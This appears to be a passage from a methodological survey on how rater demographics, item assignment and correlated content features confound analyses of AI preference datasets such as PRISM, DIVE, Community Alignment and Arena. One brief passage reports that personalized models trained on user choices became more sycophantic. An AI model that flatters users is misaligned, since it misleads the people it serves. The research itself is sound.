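The existing data allow some better comparisons. Phases 1 and 2 used the same conversations, so differences in content cannot explain any change in South Asian raters' verdicts between them. Comparing only raters in the United States would remove the effect of location. Everyone in phase 3 judged every conversation, so an interaction between race and severity estimated from that phase alone cannot reflect differences between phases.

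### Groups that judge different items

Maurer and colleagues found a false interaction of another kind in the Measuring Hate Speech data. Hindu raters seemed to respond differently to comments with many words that software could not assign to a part of speech, such as slang, misspellings and text in non-Latin scripts. After reading the comments, the researchers concluded that the result was an artifact. More Hindu raters than usual happened to receive these comments, and they tended to rate them as not hateful.

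An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that comments with nonstandard words are either harmless foreign-language posts or misspelled slurs. In every group, 5% of raters call the foreign-language posts hateful, 65% call the misspelled slurs hateful, and 20% call ordinary comments hateful.

| | Hindu raters | Other raters |
|---|---|---|
| Share of their nonstandard comments that are harmless posts | 80% | 40% |
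| Nonstandard comments they call hateful | 17% | 41% |
| Ordinary comments they call hateful | 20% | 20% |
| Apparent effect of nonstandard words | −3 points | +21 points |

The interaction is 24 points, although everyone would judge any given comment in the same way.

The artifact in the real data was large enough relative to its uncertainty that the horseshoe prior did not shrink it away. The model also had a random intercept for each comment, which should absorb differences in how hateful the comments are. But each comment had only about four ratings. If the variance between comments equals the variance between different people's ratings of the same comment, the pooling weight is 1 / (1 + 1/4) = 0.8. The model then keeps only 80% of each comment's departure from the average, and the interaction can absorb some of the rest.

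An unpooled intercept for every comment would prevent this, because the model would then compare only people who had judged the same comment. It could no longer estimate the overall effect of nonstandard words, because everyone who judges a comment sees the same words. It could still estimate the interaction, which is the gap between Hindu and other raters on comments with such words minus the gap on comments without them. Comments that only one group had judged would contribute nothing to this estimate.

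Splitting the raters into halves, as in honest estimation, does not help because Hindu raters in both halves received the same unusual mix of comments. Splitting the comments as well might reveal that a pattern arose by chance, since it would be less likely to appear in another set of comments. But if the pattern came from a deliberate policy, such as sending posts that mix Hindi and English to raters in India, it would appear in every split.

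Analysts often cannot check how items were assigned to raters. Maurer and colleagues point out that a dataset's raters may resemble the target population overall while the raters of a particular batch do not, so many items may have raters only from the largest groups. None of the four datasets they studied records which batch an item belonged to.

### When raters write their own prompts

Some raters choose their own items. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar explain why this is a problem by treating the prompt x and the two responses y and y′ together as the treatment. Each person has a potential choice L(x; y, y′) for every combination they could have seen, but the data contain only the choices for those they did see. Learning the average potential choice from the data requires three assumptions:

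- **Consistency:** the recorded choice is the one the person would make when shown that prompt and those responses.
- **Unconfoundedness:** the prompts and responses that people see are unrelated to their potential choices.
- **Positivity:** every combination of interest has some chance of appearing.

If all three hold, the average choice among people who saw a combination equals the average that everyone would have made:

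E[L(x; y, y′)] = E[L | X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′]

Unconfoundedness fails when people rate answers to their own prompts. In one of Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's examples, medical experts ask specialized questions, receive answers full of jargon and like such answers more than other people would. Jargon then looks more popular in the data than it is. If researchers had assigned the prompts at random, the experts would still prefer jargon, but this difference between groups would no longer bias the results.

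An analyst who knows which raters are experts can compare experts with experts and non-experts with non-experts. Unconfoundedness then needs to hold only within each group, but each group must have some chance of seeing every combination. This condition is called overlap. The same exact text almost never appears twice, so in practice overlap has to apply to features of the texts, such as topic and length.

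Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested what happens when overlap disappears, using HH-RLHF, a preference dataset from the AI company Anthropic. One part of it contains ordinary requests judged for helpfulness, and the other contains provocative prompts judged for harmlessness. Synthetic labels supplied the missing judgments, such as how someone concerned with harmlessness would judge an ordinary request. They trained models on 30,000 examples and varied how often the type of prompt matched the rater's goal. The table gives the percentage of choices predicted correctly on new examples:

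| Prompts that matched the goal in training | Basic model, matching | Basic model, mismatched | Adversarial model, matching | Adversarial model, mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.9 | 60.0 | 66.3 | 63.7 |
| 90% | 64.2 | 55.9 | 68.4 | 58.9 |
| 100% | 64.1 | 54.9 | 68.4 | 53.5 |

The adversarial model learns to discard information that would reveal the rater's goal, so that it can't use prompt type as a shortcut. This helped when a tenth of the training prompts were mismatched. When none were, the adversarial model did slightly worse than the basic one on mismatched prompts, and no model reached 55% accuracy on them. Accuracy on matching prompts stayed high throughout, so an ordinary test on data from the same source would not have revealed the problem.

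PRISM is the best-known dataset in which participants wrote their own prompts. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people through the online platform Prolific in late 2023 for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They asked each person to hold two conversations about anything, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something controversial. Up to four of 21 language models answered each opening prompt, and the person scored every answer from 1 to 100.

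Topics varied with who was asking. Women and nonbinary people discussed gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men, older people discussed elections and travel more than younger people, and Americans asked about abortion more often than people in any other region. After Kirk and colleagues controlled for the type of conversation, 11% of the coefficients linking identity to topic were significant at the 1% level, about eleven times as many as expected by chance.

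Comparing models within one person's conversation is fair because all the models answered the same prompt, but comparing groups is harder. Mistral-7b ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, and Llama-7b ranked seven places lower among those in Asia. These participants may have different tastes, or they may have asked about subjects that suit one model better than another. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge this problem with the hypothetical example of men asking about aliens, a subject on which GPT-4 might do badly. They based their rankings on people who had completed equal numbers of each type of conversation, which balances the types but not the topics within them.

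Recruitment also differed by country. The British and American samples each had at least 300 people and roughly matched the census on age, ethnicity and gender. For the rest of the world, Kirk and colleagues ran 33 separate national studies and balanced them by gender where they could. Comparing Americans with people in Asia therefore means comparing an approximate cross-section of one country with English-speaking Prolific users in several others.

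Confounding is less of a problem here than in the experiment without overlap, because people from different backgrounds often asked similar things. Kirk and colleagues grouped prompts with nearly the same meaning and found that 84% of the groups were at least as demographically mixed as random sampling would produce. For example, seven religious and seven nonreligious people asked some version of "Does God exist?" Individuals still disagreed when the prompt was the same. An analyst could use these groups to compare people on shared questions. The comparison would be best limited to the opening responses, because each conversation continued with the person's favorite model, so later responses depended on that person's earlier scores.

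Pooling and honest estimation do not help here either. People's interests are stable, so the same differences in topic appear in every random half of the data and become clearer as the data grow.

### Content features that occur together

Even when two groups judge the same items, an analyst can attribute a difference between them to the wrong feature. Suppose that a refusal alone lowers satisfaction by 10 points in both groups, and that adding a moral lecture lowers it by another 5 points in group A and 30 in group B. Suppose also that 80% of refusals include a lecture and no answers do. The apparent effect of refusal is then 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 14 points in group A and 10 + 0.8 × 30 = 34 in group B. An analyst who recorded only refusals would report that group B minds refusals more, although the groups differ only in how much they mind the lectures.

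Honest estimation would repeat the mistake, because 80% of the refusals in the held-out data also contain lectures. Partial pooling can't correct for a feature that nobody recorded. If the analyst had recorded lectures, ordinary shrinkage would tend to divide the difference between the two interactions, while a horseshoe prior might assign most of it to one of them, possibly the wrong one.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured how such correlations affect predictions. They used UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores responses for truthfulness and for following instructions, and made preferences depend one quarter on the first and three quarters on the second. They then trained models on sets of pairs in which the two scores were more or less closely correlated. The models saw the preferences but not the scores. The final column tests them on pairs where one response was more truthful and the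 other followed instructions better:

| Correlation in training | Expected share of conflicting pairs | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy on conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Only conflicting pairs show how raters trade one feature against the other, and few pairs conflict when the correlation is 0.9. The correlation is 0.63 in UltraFeedback as a whole.

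Whether a correlated feature is a nuisance depends on the decision being made. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* distinguishes the effect of a feature as a model produces it from the effect of changing that feature alone. A developer deciding whether the current model should refuse less often needs the first effect, so the 20-point gap in the lecture example is the right estimate. A developer who plans to keep the refusals but delete the lectures needs the second, and the gap in the refusal effect would then disappear.

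### Random assignment and edited responses

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call random assignment of prompts and responses across a representative population the gold standard. With random assignment, the items people judge don't depend on who they are. It doesn't correct for differences in who agreed to take part, and small groups can still have chance imbalances like the one among Hindu raters. Having everyone judge the same items removes those imbalances but limits how many items a study can cover. Another drawback of random assignment is that people have to judge answers to questions they might never ask.

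A compromise is to let people write their own prompts and randomize only the response. If the system stores the prompt, analysts can sample more responses to it from the same model and count the refusals. If 3 in 10 are refusals, the chance of a refusal was about 0.3, and analysts can use that figure in the doubly robust scores from the machine-learning section. Athey, Imbens and Ji show in *Estimating Causal Effects* that such data identify the effect of a feature even if nobody recorded why different users see different content.

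Comparing groups is still difficult with this design. If younger people mostly ask about politics and older people about health, the design estimates how refusals affect each group in its own conversations. These estimates are useful for predicting complaints, but a difference between them does not show that the two groups would react differently to the same refusal.

Researchers can separate the effects of features that occur together by editing a response to change only one of them. For example, they could write the same refusal with and without a lecture and randomly choose which version each rater sees. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend collecting such pairs and balancing them across demographic groups.

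Some features cannot be edited without changing others. For example, a complete answer is rarely short, so shortening it usually removes information. Athey, Imbens and Ji add that varying many features independently requires a very large sample and can produce combinations that make no sense. PRISM used a simpler method to reduce the influence of length on the scores, instructing every model to answer in 50 words or fewer.

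### Recruiting every combination of traits

Recruitment can also keep traits from being correlated. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) presents DIVE, a dataset of safety ratings for AI-generated images. The researchers combined two genders, three age groups and five ethnic groups into 30 cells, such as Black women of Generation Z, and recruited 23 to 25 people for each cell through Prolific. After excluding people who failed attention checks, they had 637 raters.

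They shuffled the 1,000 prompt-image pairs separately within each cell and gave each rater about 50, so each cell covered 936 pairs on average. This design deals with confounding from both recruitment and item assignment, because every ethnic group has about the same mix of ages and genders and judges nearly the same images. It also resembles the most efficient design in the last section.

Rastogi and colleagues aimed for 50 prompt-image pairs from each feasible combination of harm (bias, violence or sexual content) and topic. This weakens the correlation between harm and topic, though some combinations were very rare. They could not separate the effect of an offensive prompt from the effect of an offensive image, because each rater saw both.

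With these controls, group differences in how harmful raters personally found an image were modest. A random woman's rating was higher than a random man's with probability 0.55, and a random Black rater's was higher than a random White rater's with probability 0.57. A probability of 0.5 would mean no difference. When raters judged how harmful others would find the image, the probabilities fell to 0.52 and 0.53.

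Rastogi and colleagues also report a significant difference between Generation Z and Generation X, but the probability was only 0.503. By a rough calculation, its standard error would be about 0.004 even if every rating came from a different person. The personal-harm differences by gender and ethnicity are more convincing, with standard errors of about 0.013 and 0.020 if differences between people account for 30% of the variance.

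The crossed design also shows which members of a group agree with one another. Rastogi and colleagues divided the agreement within each group by its agreement with everyone else, so a ratio above 1 means that members agree more with each other than with outsiders. The ratio for Black raters was 1.12 overall, 1.39 in Generation Z, 1.30 among millennials and 1.06 in Generation X. If the Black raters in a sample happened to be young, it would be hard to tell how much of their agreement with each other depended on age.

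A further analysis simulated panels of five raters to find images that one group would flag but all other raters would consider safe. Of the 450 images in the bias category, the Black, Latinx and South Asian groups each flagged 24 to 28 that other raters considered safe. Women flagged 9 to 14 images in each category that men did not. The larger counts for ethnic groups may partly reflect noise. Each image had about 32 ratings, with about six from each ethnic group and 16 from each gender, and an average of six ratings varies much more by chance than an average of 16.

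DIVE balances only the three traits that define its cells. Politics, education and reasons for joining Prolific can still differ between cells. The equal cell sizes also don't match any real population, so an overall average from DIVE gives South Asian participants as a group the same weight as White participants.

### Adjusting and weighting after collection

When the data already exist, analysts can adjust for recorded traits, as in the chatbot example. Adjustment requires overlap as well as good records. Raters in India did not judge the phase 3 conversations, so any estimate of how they would have judged them must assume that they would respond as some other group did.

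Weighting instead makes the sample resemble a population. Fleisig and colleagues note that American workers on Mechanical Turk, another crowdwork platform, are disproportionately white and young. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, borrow a correction from survey research. Each rater in group s gets the weight

w = P_s / S_s

where P_s is the group's share of the population and S_s its share of the raters. If type A raters are two-thirds of the sample but half of the population, their weight is 0.75, and the weight for type B is 1.5. Multiplying both by 4/3 gives 1 and 2, so PAIR includes every rating from a type B rater twice when training a model.

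Eckman and colleagues tested PAIR on 3,000 tweets with simulated raters. Type A raters were 5 to 30 percentage points less likely than average to call a tweet offensive, and type B raters were more likely by the same amount. A representative dataset had six ratings from each type per tweet, and an unbalanced one had six from type A and three from type B. Models trained on the unbalanced data gave less accurate probabilities, and the error grew as the difference between the two types increased. Models trained on the PAIR data did about as well as those trained on representative data. Accuracy on yes-or-no predictions hardly changed. PAIR did not clearly improve results for hate speech, which was much rarer, except on tweets that divided the raters.

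The simulation suits the method because type was the only systematic difference between raters. Weighting reduces bias only if the traits behind the weights are related to the ratings, and it cannot correct for differences between people who join a panel and similar people who don't. Duplicated ratings add no information, so treating them as new in a multilevel model would make the intervals too narrow.

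Weighting the whole sample corrects a population average but not necessarily a difference between groups. In the chatbot example, matching the sample to the census by age would not change the false 10-point gap. Weighting the younger raters by chatbot use would remove it, with weights of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for heavy users and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for the rest. However, 100 younger raters would then provide only about as much information as 36 equally weighted ones.

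### Whether group membership causes the difference

Even a study that avoids all these problems, with representative samples and randomly assigned refusals, could find the 20-point gap from the machine-learning section. In that example, refusals mattered more to younger people only because far more of them were heavy chatbot users. The gap is real, but age doesn't affect how anyone responds to a refusal.

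Bansak (2017), in *A Generalized Framework for the Estimation of Causal Moderation Effects*, distinguishes such a gap from causal moderation, in which changing the trait would itself change the effect. Let Y(w, s) be a person's rating with refusal status w and trait s. Causal moderation is

δ = E[{Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1)} − {Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)}]

δ compares the refusal effect for the same people with and without the trait, whereas a heterogeneous effect compares the refusal effect between people who have the trait and people who don't. Randomly assigning refusals is enough to identify the heterogeneous effect. To identify δ, the trait must also be as good as random among people with the same other recorded characteristics, and each set of such people must include some with the trait and some without it. The refusal must not change the trait or those other characteristics.

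Bansak's method splits the data by treatment instead of by group. Suppose 80% of all raters are satisfied with an answer, while 50% of heavy users and 75% of others are satisfied with a refusal. Among people who saw refusals, younger and older raters with the same chatbot use are equally satisfied, so the adjusted effect of age is zero. It is also zero among people who saw answers, so the difference between the two effects is δ = 0. Splitting by age and averaging over each age group's own pattern of chatbot use would reproduce the 20 points.

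The choice of what to adjust for also affects the meaning of δ. If the PluriHarms raters who were not straight had encountered more online toxicity because of their orientation, adjusting for that experience would remove part of orientation's effect from δ. An adjusted difference of zero would then mean that the experience explains the gap, but orientation would still matter because it led to the experience.

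A developer deciding whom to recruit for next month's panel can use the 20-point gap without knowing its cause, but the cause matters more for a forecast. If older people begin to use chatbots as much as younger people do, the gap will close, which a developer who had attributed it to age would not expect.

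## Auditing preference datasets

Developers often train chatbots on preference datasets that other people collected, without knowing what the choices reward or how much the raters disagreed. An audit can answer both questions before training begins. It has six steps:

1. Find the content features that vary between paired responses.
2. Estimate the average effect of each feature on which response wins.
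3. Measure how much that effect varies between raters.
4. Test which rater features account for the variation.
5. Check the results on new raters.
6. Decide what to change in the data or the model.

The fullest example is WIMHF, which Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) introduced in *What's in My Human Feedback?* and applied to seven datasets. One contains votes from LMArena (Arena for short), a website where visitors compare anonymous models. Another comes from Reddit and treats the comment with more upvotes as the winner. The others are Community Alignment, HH-RLHF, PRISM, PKU-SafeRLHF and the preference data for Tulu 3, an open model. WIMHF uses machine learning to find content features and regressions to study the raters, so it draws on both approaches compared in earlier sections.

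### Finding the features that vary

WIMHF first uses an embedding model to turn each response into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. It then subtracts one response's list from the other's and passes the difference to a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to rebuild its input from a few features. Movva and colleagues used 32 features per dataset, of which about four are active for a typical pair. A feature's value is positive when response A has more of it and negative when response B does.

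These features start without names. To describe a feature, a language model reads five pairs with large values of it and describes what separates the responses, such as headings and lists. The model does this five times with different pairs, producing five descriptions. Another model then reads 300 new pairs for each description and marks which response fits it better. Movva and colleagues keep the description whose marks correlate best with the feature and drop the feature if that correlation is not significant. About 20 of the 32 features remain in an average dataset.

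The descriptions are approximate. The average correlation is 0.33, and with 300 pairs a description can pass with a correlation of about 0.18. A feature labeled "refuses the request" may therefore also respond to something else, and an auditor should read some of the pairs before acting on the label. The number of features is a judgment call. On Community Alignment, 24 of 32 features were distinct and interpretable, compared with 72 of 128. The longer list did not improve predictions, but an auditor who cares about a rare topic might still want it.

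This step needs no ratings, so a developer can run it before paying raters. It shows which preferences a dataset could measure. In PRISM, where participants wrote the prompts and 21 models answered them, the responses differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage. In Community Alignment, they differ more in substance, such as whether they discuss social justice or take an optimistic view.

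A preference dataset cannot reveal disagreement about a feature that never differs between the two responses in a pair. Let d be that difference, and β a rater's preference for the feature. The feature affects the choice only through β·d, which is zero for every rater if d is zero in every pair, so recruiting more raters does not help. Disagreement is also hard to detect when the feature rarely differs. If it differs in 2% of pairs, a rater who judges 100 pairs makes only about two choices that help estimate β.

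### How Community Alignment collected its data

Zhang and colleagues built Community Alignment to deal with this problem. They told one model, Llama 3.3 70B, to write several responses at once that "represent diverse values". In a test on everyday prompts, this raised the share of sets of responses with at least one that leaned toward traditional values from 15% to 60%.

They also tested whether the extra variation helps a model learn. An AI judge chose the most traditional response in each set, applying the preference as consistently as it could. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the choices. The trained model gave a more traditional answer than the untrained one 56% of the time when the choices came from PRISM's original responses, and 81% of the time when they came from responses that one model wrote to reflect diverse values.

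Asking for diverse values can produce responses that raise irrelevant ones. One answer to a beginner's question about building a website recommended a host that runs on renewable energy. Movva and colleagues found that raters chose responses emphasizing sustainability 34 percentage points less often than others. About three-quarters of the raters identified as centrist or left-leaning, and Movva and colleagues attribute the result mostly to irrelevance. A chatbot trained on these choices might avoid discussing sustainability even when a user needs it to.

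Zhang and colleagues recruited 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India through a data-labeling company, which paid them $28 to $90 an hour. Most raters worked in their own language, but the instructions were in English and the company screened for some knowledge of it. Zhang and colleagues removed more than 350 people who failed quality checks, such as spotting the only relevant response in a set.

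Zhang and colleagues collected the data in two rounds and aimed the second at groups underrepresented in the first, but the final sample still differed from their plan. Men made up 69% of the Indian raters, and 77% of the American raters had a degree or some graduate education. People over 55 had trouble with the software and needed help by video call. The researchers also identified a subset of 2,215 raters balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but they could not balance it by education.

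Raters began with preset prompts and then wrote their own. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, which lets researchers compare groups on the same content.

### Estimating average effects

For each feature, Movva and colleagues fit a logistic regression:

P(A wins) = σ(α + β·d + γ·length difference)

The length term keeps a general preference for longer responses from appearing as a preference for, say, lists. To see how much the features capture together, they compared predictions from all the features with those of a reward model, a language model that they trained on the same choices. The scores below are AUCs, for which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

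| Dataset | WIMHF features | Reward model | Share of the reward model's improvement over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 0.700 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.789 | 30% |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.766 | 67% |

An auditor can therefore explain most of what a reward model learns from Arena with a short list of features, but much less of what it learns from HH-RLHF. One reason may be that WIMHF gives each feature the same effect for every prompt, although a refusal may be welcome after one request and annoying after another. In a related model for HH-RLHF, letting the effects depend on the prompt raised the AUC from 0.647 to 0.674. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as math problems, so these figures don't cover them.

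Another check uses the explanations that some raters in Community Alignment wrote for their choice of response. An AI judge found that 60% of these explanations mentioned at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

Average effects often conflict between datasets. To compare them, Movva and colleagues had a language model label the same features in 10,000 pairs from each dataset. Flippant jokes help a response win on Reddit and Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Arena voters like an informal tone, while PRISM participants dislike it more than any other feature in the comparison. Reddit users favor responses that stress harms and negative consequences, but Community Alignment raters do not. Safety preferences also differ. Refusing a request lowers a response's chance of winning by 31 points on Arena, while complying with a violent or illegal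 request lowers it by 14 points in HH-RLHF.

A developer who mixes such datasets may train a model on preferences that cancel each other out. But the conflicts may not come from different tastes among Reddit users and PRISM participants, because the datasets also differ in their prompts, responses and instructions. The same person might enjoy a joke on Reddit but dislike one in an answer about abortion, which came up in PRISM because Kirk and colleagues asked for controversial topics.

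### How much raters differ over prose and lists

Of the seven datasets, only Community Alignment had enough choices from each rater to measure differences between individuals. Movva and colleagues fit a separate regression for each rater and then combined the slopes, allowing for the noise in each. This gives a random-slope model, with an average slope and a standard deviation between raters for every feature.

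The most divisive feature was prose instead of lists. Its average slope was −0.37, so most raters preferred lists, but the standard deviation was 0.42. The table shows what these numbers imply for two responses that differ by one standard deviation in this feature and are otherwise equally good:

| Rater | Slope | Chance of choosing the response with more prose |
|---|---|---|
| Two standard deviations toward lists | −1.21 | 23% |
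| One standard deviation toward lists | −0.79 | 31% |
| Average | −0.37 | 41% |
| One standard deviation toward prose | 0.05 | 51% |
| Two standard deviations toward prose | 0.47 | 62% |

A rater prefers prose if their slope is above zero, and zero is 0.37/0.42 = 0.88 standard deviations above the average slope. In a bell curve, 19% of raters are at least that far above the average. Movva and colleagues report 18%, and rounding accounts for the difference. Many of these raters have only a weak preference, since only about 9% of all raters would choose the response with more prose more than 55% of the time.

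The 18% figure also depends on the assumption that raters' slopes follow a bell curve. If 10% of raters had a slope of 0.89 and the rest had a slope of −0.51, the average and standard deviation would be the same, but only 10% would prefer prose, and they would prefer it strongly. If the two slopes were instead 0.27 and −0.64, the share who prefer prose could be 30%. Carelessness could also account for some of the spread, because a rater who often clicks at random has a slope close to zero, but it could not explain clearly positive slopes.

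The share of raters on the minority side is a poor measure of disagreement by itself:

| Feature | Average slope | Standard deviation | Share on the minority side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose instead of a list | −0.37 | 0.42 | 19% |
| Drafts without an outline or template | −0.25 | 0.22 | 13% |
| Cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details | −0.26 | 0.21 | 11% |
| Emphasis on sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10% |
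| Practical suggestions instead of ethical or systemic critiques | 0.39 | 0.22 | 4% |
| No discussion of food | 0.02 | 0.07 | 39% |

Based on the bell curve, an estimated 39% of raters are on the minority side about food, more than for any other feature here, but almost no rater's choices depend much on food. A developer deciding what to personalize should look at the standard deviation before the minority share.

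### Differences by country, politics and education

Movva and colleagues then tested whether the effects differed by country, politics, education, age and gender. These are some of the strongest results:

| Trait | Feature whose effect differed | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | Cultural or spiritual reflections | 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Politics | Emphasis on sustainability | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Country | Drafts without an outline or template | 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
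| Country | Traditional, cautious choices that respect authority | 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Education | Prose instead of a list | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Education | Practical suggestions instead of critiques | 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ |

The preference for prose or lists also differed by age and gender. The paper gives p-values for these differences but not their size or direction, so it does not show whether people with more education like lists more or less.

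The p-values are probably too small because the tests treat one person's choices as independent of each other (see the section on repeated ratings). Each test compares two regressions, one of which lets the feature's effect differ between groups, and neither regression has a term for the rater.

The size of the error depends on how much raters differ. When choices are close to even, a slope estimated from m choices has a sampling variance of about 4/m, or 0.04 for 100 choices, which is roughly the median in this analysis. Raters' true slopes for prose also vary, with a variance of 0.42² = 0.18. The test ignores this variance, so its test statistic is about (0.04 + 0.18)/0.04 ≈ 5.4 times too large. Correcting it would raise the p-value for gender from 0.000005 to about 0.05 and the one for education to about 0.1. Raters differ less about cultural or spiritual reflections, so the test statistic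 for that feature is only about 2.1 times too large, and the difference by politics would still have a p-value of a few in a million after correction. These rough calculations assume that every rater contributed equally, but they suggest that the demographic differences are least reliable for the feature on which raters differ most.

Movva and colleagues adjusted their threshold for the number of features but not for the five traits. Of the 17 differences that passed, 11 would still pass if the threshold were adjusted for both, without any correction for repeated ratings.

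Raters wrote many of their own prompts, so the comparison by politics could also reflect that people with different politics judged answers to different questions. Movva and colleagues removed non-English conversations, and raters in France, Italy and Brazil worked in their own languages, so the country comparison is probably mostly between Americans and Indians who worked in English.

The analysis already produces one slope per rater, so an auditor could easily run a better test by limiting the data to shared prompts and comparing these slopes between groups, with one row per person. This would also show how much of the disagreement a trait explains. For example, if two equally large education groups differed by 0.2 in their average slope for prose, education would account for only about 6% of the variance between raters. An auditor could also grow a forest on the slopes to look for combinations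 of traits that nobody had listed.

### Checking the results on new raters

Movva and colleagues randomly split the raters into halves and, in each half, estimated the standard deviation of the raters' slopes for each of 31 features. The two sets of estimates had a rank correlation of 0.77, so the features that raters disagreed about most were largely the same in both halves. This supports the finding that people disagree about prose and lists, but it does not test the demographic differences.

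Community Alignment's second round is a natural test of these differences. Movva and colleagues used datasets as they stood in May 2025, before Zhang and colleagues collected the second round that September and October. An auditor could write down the expected direction and size of each difference found in the first round, then estimate it among raters who joined in the second. If each person judged 100 pairs, about 85 raters per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.2 in the slope for prose. Detecting a gap of 0.1 with the same probability would require about 340 per group.

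Simulated raters would be cheaper than human raters, but they are a poor substitute in an audit that looks for differences between people, because it needs accurate individual judgments. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Leqi and colleagues (2026) invited 530 PRISM participants back after two years to compare four chatbots, and also had GPT-4o simulate each person. The simulated raters broadly reproduced the overall ranking of the chatbots. But even when given a person's actual conversations, GPT-4o picked that person's favorite only 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The person's own numerical ratings identified their top-ranked chatbot 69% of the time.

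### Relabeling choices

The most direct way to address an unwanted preference is to change the data. Movva and colleagues found that Arena voters tended to prefer responses that complied with toxic requests over refusals. They took up to 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, reversed the recorded choices and trained a reward model on the edited data.

They tested the reward model on RewardBench 2, where it has to pick the best of four responses. Before the change, its accuracy on safety questions was 8.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing, because it had learned to favor unsafe responses. After 1,000 reversals, accuracy was 46.2%. Its performance on other subjects, such as math and following instructions, did not clearly change. This is a large effect from a small edit, although the model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong. A developer would want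 to check whether the new model favors refusing harmless requests.

The same reversals changed Arena's ranking of chatbots. Of 30 models, 16 gained or lost at least 50 points on its Elo rating scale, which is borrowed from chess, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which gained 112.

The main objection to relabeling is that it overrides the raters and records a choice that nobody made. In *Position*, Xu and colleagues argue that differences between raters' judgments are worth preserving for their own sake because they express the range of human values. If a developer can reverse any choice it dislikes, there is much less reason to collect preferences from the public.

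The case for relabeling is that a voter's choice can affect people who had no vote. Someone who asks for instructions to hurt another person will prefer the chatbot that provides them, but a developer has good reasons not to train on that preference. This argument is strongest when the harm falls on others, and weaker for some of the pairs that rank highest on the refusal feature. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a preprint of the same study, includes a few examples. In one, the user asked for an interview with a plane crash survivor who hints at having eaten the other passengers. Voters who preferred the story to a refusal may simply have enjoyed dark comedy.

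A developer can reduce the problem by reading the pairs and reversing only those that break a written policy. It could also drop those pairs instead, or teach safety with separate data. In each case, it can keep the original choices and publish the changes. Xu and colleagues point to courts, which issue one binding ruling but also record dissenting opinions. A relabeled dataset that includes the original votes would work similarly.

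### Personalizing chosen features

When raters disagree about something harmless, a developer may not need to apply one preference to everyone. Movva and colleagues tested personalizing only whether responses used prose or lists. They chose formatting because tailoring it carries little risk, whereas a chatbot that adapts to each user's politics could create an echo chamber.

They first estimated the average effects from raters with few choices. For each remaining rater, they then used 1 to 16 of that rater's conversations to adjust the slope for prose, pulling it toward the average as in partial pooling. With 16 conversations, the AUC on the rater's other choices rose by up to 1.1%.

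It makes sense to personalize only the features that raters disagree about, because the pooling weight from the section on multilevel models puts little weight on a person's own data for the others. Sixteen conversations contain about 40 choices, which gives a person's slope a sampling variance of about 0.1. For prose, the weight on the person's own data is then 0.18/(0.18 + 0.1), or about 0.64. For mentions of food, where raters hardly differ, it is about 0.05, so personalizing would achieve almost nothing. With a single conversation, the weight for prose is only about 0.1. Fewer conversations are needed if people see pairs with a large difference in format, because a pair with twice the difference provides about four times as much information.

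A gain of 1.1% in prediction does not show that users would notice. PRISM-X provides more direct evidence. Kirk and colleagues trained one version of Llama 3.1 8B on everyone's choices in PRISM and another that also learned a short code for each person. A third version received a written description of the person instead of extra training, and the fourth was the generic model. Participants talked to all four without knowing which was which and rated each from 0 to 100:

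| Version | Chosen after the first response | Rating compared with the generic model |
|---|---|---|
| Training with a code for each person | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Training on everyone's choices | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Generic model | 22.0% | – |
| Description of the person in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Personal training therefore added only about 1.5 points to the gain from training on everyone's choices. The difference was statistically significant in the ratings, but not in how often people ranked each version first after a full conversation.

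This small average gain could have several explanations. PRISM has a median of 19 comparisons per person, compared with 67 in Community Alignment, so the model had little to learn from. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people who ask different kinds of questions may also get suitable answers from a model that knows nothing else about them. The benefit may also be concentrated in a minority. If personalization produced a gain of 8 points for the 18% of people who prefer prose and none for everyone else, the average gain would be about 1.4 points. Reporting how the gains vary between people would help distinguish these explanations. The written descriptions might also work better in a model larger than the open models Kirk and colleagues tried, which had 8 and 70 billion parameters.

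People may have rewarded some traits that are not good for them. Both trained versions were more sycophantic than the others and more inclined to act like a friend, and participants gave higher ratings to responses with these traits. Training also made the responses longer, which explained part of the advantage, but the personalized version still had a significant lead over the generic model after adjustment for length. If personalization were limited to features such as formatting, users who rewarded flattery would not get a more flattering chatbot as a result.

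### Reweighting and collecting new data

Reweighting, which Xu and colleagues suggest for preference data, can correct a sample that has too few people from some group, but it cannot resolve a disagreement. Suppose a group making up 20% of the raters has an average slope of −0.1 for prose, and everyone else averages −0.5. The overall average is −0.42. Doubling the group's share to 40% changes it only to −0.34, so a model with one set of preferences for everyone would still favor lists. Reweighting is more useful when the groups want opposite things and the sample misrepresents their sizes, because it can then reverse the overall preference.

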